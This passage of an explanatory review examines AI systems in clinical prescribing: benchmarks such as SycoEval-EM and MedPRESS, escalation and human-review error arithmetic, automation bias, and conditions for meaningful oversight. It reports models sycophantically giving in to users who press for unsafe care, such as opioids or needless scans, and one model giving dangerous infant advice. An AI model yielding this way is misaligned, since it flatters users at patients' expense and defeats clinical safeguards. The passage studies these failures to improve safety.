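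Later studies pressed models for longer. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had one model play an emergency department patient who wanted an opioid for back pain, an antibiotic for a viral sinus infection, or a CT scan for a migraine, all of which the guidelines advise against. A second model played the doctor, with the relevant guideline in its instructions, and had to keep refusing for ten exchanges. Peng and colleagues tested 19 models in October 2025, with 75 conversations each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3 Mini never gave in, while Mistral Medium 3.1 always did. The patient's choice of tactic made almost no difference, as fear, anecdotes, insistence and invented studies each worked between 35% and 39% of the time.

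The type of request mattered more. The models agreed to 44% of requests for scans but only 27% of requests for opioids. Peng and colleagues suspect that models resist better when the harm is vivid and immediate, as with addiction, than when it is slow and uncertain, as with radiation.

*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) uses 600 five-turn conversations with the user's messages fixed in advance. The user begins with a question that contains an unsafe belief and ends by demanding that the model agree. Averaged over 20 mostly open models, unsafe agreement rose from 5.9% of answers at the first turn to 75.7% at the last. Testing only the first question would have made these models look fairly safe. Even GPT-5.4-Mini, which did best, agreed with something unsafe at least once in half of its conversations. Telling models not to be sycophantic lowered the overall rate of unsafe agreement from about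 58% to 44%.

In the newest of these studies, *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 cases in which the user is not the patient but seeks advice for a child, an ageing parent or an animal. In some conversations the user only asks follow-up questions, and in others the user keeps asking for an option that is worse for the patient. The last two columns of the table show how often a model's advice became inappropriate within five turns, counting only the cases it had first answered appropriately.

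| Model | Appropriate first answer | Advice went wrong, neutral user | Advice went wrong, user wanted worse care |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% |

The two tests are too different to show whether Claude became less safe between Sonnet 4.5, which never gave in to Peng's patients, and Sonnet 5. Peng and colleagues put the guideline in the model's instructions and counted only agreement to the specific request as a failure. Mishra and colleagues supplied the facts of the case but no guideline, and counted any plan that left the patient meaningfully worse off.

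The table may also overstate the effect. Two medical trainees read 60 of the conversations. In those that allowed a direct comparison, a user who wanted worse care raised the failure rate by 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points according to the trainees, compared with 46.7 according to the automated judge. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size seems uncertain. Mishra and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which are newer and might be less affected by such users.

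### Consent and refusal

A safe system can respect a patient while resisting some of her requests. If she refuses apixaban after hearing what it does, the system would accept her decision even if it is a mistake, because she has a right to refuse. It would turn down her demand for an antibiotic to treat a virus, since she has no corresponding right to get it. In both cases, it would tell her honestly what it recommends. Her son has much less standing to refuse on her behalf while she can decide for herself.

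Current models do not seem to treat a patient's request very differently from her child's. In 112 of the elder-care cases, Mishra and colleagues had the same request for worse care come either from the patient or from her adult child. The request raised the failure rate by 35.4 percentage points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 when it came from the child, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The scoring doesn't settle the moral question, though, because a model that recommended the better treatment but accepted the patient's refusal might be counted as failing her.

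A simpler measure of respect for consent in the same conversations is whether the model tried to find out what the patient wanted. When an adult child pressed for worse care for a parent, the models asked about the parent's wishes, or suggested checking them, in only 12.6% of the answers where their advice first became inappropriate. In conversations where the advice stayed appropriate throughout, they did so in only 17.5% of final answers.

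Tests built on ethical dilemmas mostly measure whether a model writes about the right considerations, which is easier than making safe decisions. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten open models 400 clinical dilemmas. The other nine models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of four standard principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy (which includes informed consent), avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Without special instructions, the models averaged 1.89 for doing good. Their scores for autonomy were lower, between 1.41 and 1.72.

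*PrinciplismQA* (2025) found nearly the reverse. Most models did best on autonomy and justice and worst on doing good, often because they put the patient's choice or fairness ahead of the best medical outcome. The results may differ because of how answers were scored. Yang and colleagues credit an answer with doing good when it contains practical, well-grounded advice, which fluent models produce easily. Either way, a hospital should not rely on a general claim that AI does or doesn't respect autonomy. The models tested in *MedConstBench* are also well behind current ones.

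Models respond to whether a choice was informed. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) describes a patient whose own behaviour had put him at risk of kidney failure. In some versions he knew the risk, and in others he had no way of finding out. The paper reports that nearly all of 19 model configurations were more sensitive to this difference than people were. This is mildly encouraging, but the question in that study was how far to hold a patient responsible for the past, whereas a prescribing system has to check that a patient understands what she is agreeing to now.

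The values a model favours can also depend on whose decision the prompt describes. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that models favour autonomy when the prompt assigns the decision to the patient, welfare when it assigns it to the clinician, and fairness when it assigns it to a committee. A patient's refusal should carry as much weight when a clinician types the question as when the patient does. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) argues for a more direct test, in which researchers change only what a patient says she values and see whether the recommendation changes.

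### Staying within the task

There is less direct evidence about whether clinical models stay within their assigned tasks, perhaps because engineers can enforce some limits without relying on the model. For example, if the connection to the pharmacy accepts only drugs on an approved list, it will reject anything else the model tries to prescribe.

A limit that exists only as a written instruction is much weaker. Peng and colleagues gave the guideline to every model they tested, and six of the 19 still gave in most of the time. Written ethical policies also have uneven effects. Yang and colleagues found that a policy based on World Health Organization guidance produced the best overall ethics score of the options they tried for eight of the ten models, but made Llama-3-8B worse on all four principles. A short instruction to "first, do no harm" slightly or moderately lowered the autonomy score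 of eight models. A clinic that writes such an instruction would need to test it on the exact model it uses, and again whenever the supplier changes the model.

Technical limits on prescribing also do not restrict the other advice a system gives. In one simulated conversation that Mishra and colleagues describe, a parent asks about a baby with a respiratory infection. Kimi K2.5 correctly advised against antiviral drugs, but it also told the parent to tilt the cot mattress, and a sloping surface can block a baby's breathing. A system that could not prescribe anything could still have given that advice.

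### Cases the system should not decide

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether models can tell when they have enough information. For each of 50 synthetic patients, they revealed a quarter, half, three quarters and then all of the evidence, which gave 200 situations. In each, the model could diagnose the patient, ask for one more piece of evidence, or hand the patient to a clinician. The prompt did not indicate how much evidence was missing.

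Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed on what to do in 137 of the 200 situations. Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three quarters of the evidence. Qwen still requested more evidence in half of the cases when it had all of it. It had no way to detect that none was left, but a clinic using it would send many patients away to get information that does not exist. Qwen's requests did not clearly help it either. It was somewhat more likely to make a diagnosis after seeing the item it had requested than after seeing a random one, but it was not reliably more accurate.

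Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* tests how well some of the newest models use intake notes to decide which of 900 synthetic patients need prompt attention. The scoring penalizes missing a serious case seven times as heavily as escalating a harmless one. A perfect score is 100, and escalating every patient with the same heart attack warning scores 0. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5, but its lead over Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro was too small to be sure of. The leading models missed at most about 10% of the serious cases and escalated 20% to 40% of the harmless ones.

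These figures are provisional. Cortico makes clinical software, and three of the models on the board helped write the rules or the medical reference used for scoring. Cortico also found that DDXPlus, the public dataset its patients came from, often conflicted with other references about the same patient, and it corrected or removed the doubtful cases. Yang and Wu used DDXPlus too, apparently without such corrections. That weakens their accuracy results but not their finding that the models differ on when to decide.

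### When dividing the work makes it safer

Recognising hard cases matters because it can make a system safer than either the software or the clinicians alone. In selective decision-making, the software decides the cases it handles well and escalates the others. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any study.

Out of 1,000 patients, 700 are easy cases and 300 are hard. The AI errs on 1% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones. Clinicians err on 2% of the easy cases, perhaps because routine work makes them careless, and on 5% of the hard ones.

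| Who decides | Errors on 700 easy cases | Errors on 300 hard cases | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7 | 30 | 3.7% |
| Clinicians alone | 14 | 15 | 2.9% |
| AI on easy cases, clinicians on hard ones | 7 | 15 | 2.2% |

The AI is worse than the clinicians overall, but adding it prevents seven errors in every 1,000 cases. The clinicians also have 700 fewer patients to see.

This assumes that the system sorts the cases perfectly. Each hard case it wrongly keeps adds 0.05 expected errors, because the AI's error rate on hard cases is five percentage points higher than the clinicians'. Each easy case it needlessly escalates adds 0.01. If it keeps 140 of the 300 hard cases, the total rises from 22 errors to 29, eliminating the advantage over clinicians alone. If it also escalates 30% of the easy cases, a rate in the range of the best models on Cortico's leaderboard, it can keep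 only 98 hard cases before the advantage disappears.

Even that is too optimistic, because it assumes that the AI does equally well on all hard cases. A system is likely to do worst on the hard cases it misclassifies as easy. Suppose it misclassifies 60 of the 300 hard cases and would get 18 of them wrong. It would get 12 of the other 240 wrong, so its error rate on hard cases is still 10%. It escalates the 240 and decides the 60 itself. Clinicians make 12 errors on the escalated cases, and the AI makes 18 on the hard cases it kept and 7 on the easy ones. The total is 37, the same as if the AI had decided every case, even though it correctly identified four fifths of the hard cases.

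Limiting a system's autonomy can therefore make it safer. This works best when the limit does not depend on the system's own judgement of how difficult a case is. A rule against renewing apixaban without a recent kidney test would have protected the woman in the invented case, however ordinary her request looked. The system's judgement can add to such rules, but on present evidence it should not replace them. Clinicians also need to have time for the cases they receive and be better than the AI at handling them. If nobody reads an escalation, the effect is the same as doing nothing, which did worse than every model on NOHARM.

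### What an average error rate hides

Two services with the same 2.2% error rate on renewals could differ in safety if one delays harmless refills and the other causes bleeds. NOHARM's main score accounts for severity by counting a severe error as 24 mild ones. The exact ratio is a matter of judgment, as is the decision to weight all errors equally.

Rare disasters are hard to measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in to none of the 75 patients in the test by Peng and colleagues, but they calculated that its true rate of giving in could be as high as 4.9%. As a rule of thumb, if no disaster occurs in n cases, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3/n. To show that a prescribing system causes severe harm less than once in 10,000 decisions, a company would need about 30,000 decisions in a row without any, and someone would have to follow up the patients closely enough to detect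 any such harm.

An average can also hide a weakness confined to one kind of request. Under sustained pressure, GPT-5 gave in to 17.3% of Peng's patients overall. It agreed to 52% of the requests for a scan but to none of the requests for an opioid or an antibiotic.

The same thing can happen with groups of patients. In another illustrative example, a service makes 10,000 renewals with 220 errors, a rate of 2.2%. If 500 of the patients have poor kidney function and 75 of the errors fall on them, their error rate is 15%, while everyone else's is about 1.5%. The service could protect these patients by escalating all of them, but then they would wait longer for their medicine. It would have to count errors and delays separately for each group, with enough cases in each to give reliable rates. NOHARM has only ten base cases in each specialty, far too few for that.

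## How many of the machine's errors does a human reviewer catch?

A clinic that doubts whether its software can recognise hard cases may ask a clinician to check every decision. Her review will remove some of the software's errors but will probably also add a few, because reviewers sometimes overturn correct decisions.

### When review lowers the error rate

Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is then:

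e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the errors she misses, and the second covers those she introduces. Review lowers the error rate only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

The table shows two invented cases of 10,000 decisions each. In both, the reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overturns 0.5% of the correct decisions.

| | Machine errs in 2% of cases | Machine errs in 0.5% of cases |
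|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 200 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 80 | 20 |
| Correct decisions she overturns | 49 | 50 |
| Errors after review | 129 (about 1.3%) | 70 (about 0.7%) |

The same reviewer cuts total errors by about a third with the worse machine but raises them by 40% with the better one. Her review makes no net difference when the machine's error rate is about 0.8%. With the better machine, she would hardly lower the total even if she caught all 50 errors, because she would still introduce about 50 of her own.

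A reviewer who catches the more serious errors may still be worth having even if she increases the total number. With the better machine, she removes 30 errors and adds 50, so she does more good than harm if the errors she removes are on average at least 1.7 times as harmful as the ones she adds. That seems likely for many renewals, since a wrong refusal usually causes only a delay and a phone call. It is less clear for a drug like apixaban, since a patient who runs out may have a stroke.

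How often reviewers agree with the software matters in Utah's pilots, but it is not enough to determine *d*. If the machine is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 98% of the time, the reviewer in the table agrees 98.3% of the time, and a reviewer who signs everything unread agrees every time. Measuring *d* requires knowing which decisions were wrong.

The formula describes prior review. In retrospective review, a physician who reads a 5% sample and catches 60% of the errors in it will find only 3% of all errors, often after the patient has taken the drug. This may be enough to show that a system has a fault, but it protects few of the patients the fault affects.

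### What reviewers caught in experiments

Few studies allow an estimate of both *d* and *f*. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) used the task most like approving a renewal. Thirty US pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each one, 100 times with AI help and 100 times without. The AI showed half of the pharmacists only whether the pills matched, and showed the other half its confidence as well.

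Pharmacists who saw only the AI's verdict caught 76.7% of the bottles it wrongly approved, and those who also saw its confidence caught 83.3%. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so each percentage is based on about 30 decisions, and the difference between the displays is two bottles. The estimates of *f* are more reliable. Pharmacists rejected 0.8% of the bottles the AI correctly approved when they saw only its verdict, and 5.9% when they also saw its confidence.

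In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) built a mock hospital ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and an actor playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and a blood pressure drug. They then saw doses that they believed an AI had recommended, and said whether they would stop a machine from giving them automatically. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% including those for which they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones.

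A third estimate comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), in which 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer and sources from an AI called CORA and could change their answers. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that the physicians' final answer was right in 31 of those 92. Their final answer was wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right.

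Biro and colleagues measured only *d*. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one fixed all four. Even so, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

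The last column of the table gives the machine error rate above which review would reduce total errors, counting every error equally.

| Study | Errors caught (*d*) | Correct decisions overturned (*f*) | Review helps above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lester and colleagues, verdict only | 77% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Lester and colleagues, with confidence | 83% | 5.9% | 7% |
| Festor and colleagues | 83% | 29% | 26% |
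| Chanda and colleagues | 34% | 10% | 24% |
| Biro and colleagues | 33% | not measured | unknown |

The 26% figure makes the intensive care physicians look worse than they were. Nobody knows the best doses for sepsis, so a physician who stops a safe recommendation and gives her own dose may do no harm. The severity of errors also matters for the pharmacists. If 1.5% of the AI's approvals were wrong, pharmacists who saw its confidence would reject nearly five correct bottles for each wrong one they caught. A pharmacy would probably accept that, since a rejected correct bottle only needs a second look, while approving a wrong one can poison someone. Lester and colleagues also prefer needless checks to missed errors.

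The estimates of *d* vary so widely that a hospital could not assume any of them for its own reviewers. The intensive care physicians did well at catching extreme doses, but they were under no time pressure. The physicians who read drafted messages had to notice a false or missing statement in fluent prose, which is closer to what a reviewer of a language model's work must do.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

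Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led one to reject it. Researchers first described it among pilots. In the best-known medical experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

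*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that when the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, the share fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Language models have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

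Physicians offered AI recommendations without these errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered faulty recommendations in three of their six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Scores probably fell by more than this average on the three faulty cases, because the other three came with sound advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether faulty advice was worse than none.

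Physicians don't accept all of the machine's advice, however. In 48 decisions in the dermatology study, they had the right answer before seeing wrong advice from CORA, and they kept it in 31. They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. The numbers are small, but chance does not easily explain so wide a gap. Citations are supposed to help a reviewer check the machine, but here a citation that seemed to support its advice often led physicians to drop a correct answer.

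A model's suggestions may affect less experienced doctors the most, for better or worse. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not improve specialists' performance. When the suggestions were biased, much of the benefit disappeared. A service that assigns its newest staff to review routine decisions may therefore get less protection from the model's errors than it expects.

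### Does a doctor improve on the machine?

In several trials, a doctor and an AI together did not do better than the AI alone, which they should if review works. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial on treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the combination did not automatically beat GPT-4 alone.

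Goh's group suspected that physicians were using the software badly, so some of its members helped design a version that compares its analysis with the clinician's and comments on the differences. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested it on 70 US physicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the score of either group that used it. The new design helped physicians use the AI much more effectively, but they still added nothing measurable to its accuracy.

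The dermatology study allows a more direct comparison. The physicians were wrong in 29.2% of decisions when they answered alone and in 17.4% after seeing CORA's answer. CORA itself was wrong in 12.5%. The physicians did better with CORA's help, but on average they made its answers worse.

Physicians did much better against a weak system. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) examined an AI whose recommendations were better than past doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex decisions. Physicians who saw the AI's plain recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following it. Sivaraman and colleagues think the poor advice prompted physicians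 to reconsider.

The model explains much of this pattern. A reviewer has more errors to catch and fewer correct decisions to spoil when the AI is wrong in 68% of cases than when it is wrong in 12.5%. Reviewing only complex cases may therefore be more useful than reviewing every case, provided that somebody can identify the complex ones. However, the physicians in these trials were solving the cases themselves with AI help. A physician who only approves finished decisions might overturn fewer good ones but also catch fewer bad ones.

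### Why reviewers miss errors

Errors are much rarer in a good service than in an experiment. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in one group were wrong. Lester and colleagues used an AI that is normally about 98.5% accurate, but they chose images that lowered its accuracy to 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough errors. A physician who reads 100 renewals a day from software that errs in 0.5% of them will see, on average, one error every two days.

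Long runs of correct answers probably make people less careful. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which trust in an automated system rose after each success and fell after each failure. This suggests that a reviewer's trust is highest after weeks without seeing an error. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial on prescription checking, warns that when software flags risky orders, pharmacists may take the absence of a flag as proof that an order is correct.

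For both reasons, the experiments probably overestimate how many rare errors reviewers would catch. A physician may care more about a real patient than about a written case, which might partly offset this bias.

Time is also short in practice. The Pakistani trial's registration on MedPath lists time constraints, fatigue and financial incentives among the factors that can worsen automation bias. Careful review can use up the time that the software was meant to save. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI drafts with real replies, drawing on 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing the drafts than they would writing the replies themselves. A clinic that bought the software to save time then has a reason to want quicker reviews.

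More time would not help a reviewer catch errors she would have made herself. In 44 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physician had also been wrong before seeing its answer, and none of those decisions ended up right. Even physicians who never gave in to bad advice would have caught only about half of CORA's errors. In the pharmacy research, 93% of the AI's misidentifications were between pills of the same colour and shape, which people presumably confuse too. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study in which models also showed cognitive biases known from doctors, often more strongly than the doctors did.

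In the invented apixaban case, *d* is zero however careful the reviewer is, because nothing in the woman's answers points to her kidneys.

Seeing the machine's answer first may also pull a reviewer towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Having her commit to her own answer beforehand might prevent this, but the evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when they answered first, and another in which veterinary radiologists did worse that way because they rarely changed their minds afterwards. Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference, although physicians who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI in that study was usually right, so following it more closely would tend to raise physicians' scores. In cases where it was wrong, physicians who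 saw its answer first might do worse.

Anchoring can affect the software too, which makes its second opinion less useful if it has already received the clinician's. In a sample of 58 of their cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It did so in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when it had already received the clinician's answer.

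### What happens to skills that doctors stop using

A reviewer may also get worse at catching errors over the years if the software does most of the work she would otherwise practise on. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

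Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared 795 procedures from before its introduction with 648 from after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

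Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly to blame. A doctor used to having growths marked on her screen may search less actively without that help.

The study was observational, so something else might have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the workload. After the AI arrived, the centres randomly assigned procedures to be done with or without it, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, so doctors did not simply keep the AI for the patients most likely to have growths. This eases the concern, but the comparison between before and after was still not random. The drop also appeared within months, which seems fast for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have changed how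 they searched, and such a habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

Nobody has yet shown the same effect in doctors who review prescriptions. If it exists there, a service's reviewers could go from catching most errors to catching few, while the agreement rate looked better each year.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Physicians who took the 20-hour training course in Pakistan were still misled by wrong advice. The trial included no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

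A later trial from Pakistan had more success. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

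This remedy is inexpensive and the gain is useful, though it may be smaller in practice. The researchers had inserted the errors, so the three other models had no particular reason to share them. Several models are more likely to share a real error, and the light beside it could then be green.

Showing pharmacists the machine's confidence had less certain benefits. They caught slightly more wrong approvals but rejected many more correct bottles. They also worked faster in most situations.

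The form of an explanation also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared formats among radiologists. They did best with step-by-step reasoning, and were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when given a list of possible diagnoses. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, a plain recommendation led to better decisions than less prescriptive advice, which produced the best treatment only 42.9% of the time. Either result would be hard to predict from the idea that reviewers need more information.

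Another option is for the AI to give advice only when it disagrees with the person. Kim and colleagues tried this with 50 pharmacists, who lost more trust in the AI when it wrongly challenged a correct decision than when it had shown the same mistaken advice from the start. The study measured trust rather than errors, but pharmacists who stop trusting the challenges may dismiss the correct ones.

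Some developers have redesigned the reviewer's whole task. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI interviews the patient but gives no individual advice until a physician has authorised it. In simulated consultations, the supervising physicians strongly preferred the AI's work to that of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors who followed the same rules. This suggests that doctors can fit reviewing advice before it is given into their day. Their preference is poor evidence that they would catch errors, since the physicians who missed most of the faulty message drafts also liked those drafts.

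### When the AI checks the clinician

The roles can also be reversed, with software checking a clinician's decisions for mistakes. In Nairobi, a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often see patients without a doctor. Njeri told a reporter that she would normally have missed the sign and sent the child home (Michigan Public, 2026). She credited a tool called AI Consult, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

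AI Consult runs inside the electronic records of the Penda Health clinics. It checks what the clinical officer types and automatically warns her if the diagnosis or treatment looks wrong, but she can ignore the warning. *Kenya's AI Consult reduces errors in 20000 clinical encounters* (Shroff, 2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the 2025 study of these clinics (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support*). Several of the study's researchers worked for Penda.

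A randomised trial followed in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). It enrolled 9,691 patients and assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which used GPT-4o at the time. An expert panel judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. It had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI, but it was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

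The AI improved the care that clinicians recorded. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that a treatment plan was appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult as without it. Better plans should lead to better health, but most primary care patients recover anyway, which makes the benefit hard to detect. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

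The trial also suggests that this design loses much of its value when clinicians don't act on the AI's advice. The panel examined 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised its most serious alert. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4%. When AI does the checking, *d* depends on how many errors it flags and how often the clinician then acts on the flag. In Nairobi, the clinicians' response seems to have limited *d* more than the AI's flagging did.

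An important advantage of the design over human review is that software does not get bored after a thousand correct prescriptions. A false alarm also does little damage if the clinician recognises it as false. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, which cost about four cents per patient. But a clinician still has to see every patient, so a renewal service that exists to avoid that visit cannot simply adopt the design. Such a service could have a second AI check the first and send disagreements to a physician. How well this worked would depend on how often the two AIs made the same mistake, which trials with planted errors cannot measure.

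## What must an overseer be able to do?

A low detection rate can have several causes. A physician who approves AI renewals may have no kidney test to look at, no time to look, or no practical way to stop a renewal she doubts. Her signature looks the same in each case. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have tried to specify what she would need for that signature to count as oversight.

### Tracking and tracing

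The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where the worry was that having a person somewhere in the chain of decision might not be enough. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the phrase a philosophical account with two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
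- **Tracing:** people can always trace what the system did back to at least one human being in the chain of design and operation.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain both conditions, tracking and tracing. A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Tracing requires the person to understand what the system can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it, not just to be named in the records.

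The invented apixaban renewal fails the first condition. The system would have renewed the same dose whether the woman's kidneys were healthy or failing, so it did not track one of a physician's main reasons for choosing a dose. The renewal probably fails the second condition as well. The prescription traces back to the physician whose name is on it, but she never saw the request and may not have known that the form left out kidney function. Whoever wrote the form knew which questions it included but may not have known why a kidney test matters, so it's possible that nobody in the chain knew both.

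A system can also track narrow reasons well but broad ones badly. Baum and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that brakes, merges and yields correctly but ignores its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A renewal system could match every drug name and refill date but ignore the purpose of the treatment.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. A system that checks what a careful physician would check, and is run by people who understand its limits, could be under meaningful human control even while those people are all asleep. Having a person sign every renewal might not be enough to provide that control.

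The account leaves open whose reasons should count. The company that runs a renewal service wants many renewals, the physician wants safe doses, and the patient may mostly want to avoid a trip to the clinic. A system that tracked only the company's reasons would be dangerous, even though it responded very well to some people's reasons.

### Four conditions on the person

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. A physician with a queue of AI renewals to approve could fail to meet any of them.

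**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The physician has it if pressing "reject" stops the prescription. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work. If the service sends every renewal to the pharmacy after an hour whether or not she has opened it, her button is a pseudo-option for most of the queue. She may also need options beyond approving and rejecting, such as ordering a test or calling the patient when she suspects a kidney problem, or halting the whole service when she notices the same mistake five times.

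**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and the action that would reduce it. The overseer needs to know the patient's relevant history and what the software does not check. A screen that shows the patient's answers and a green tick provides neither.

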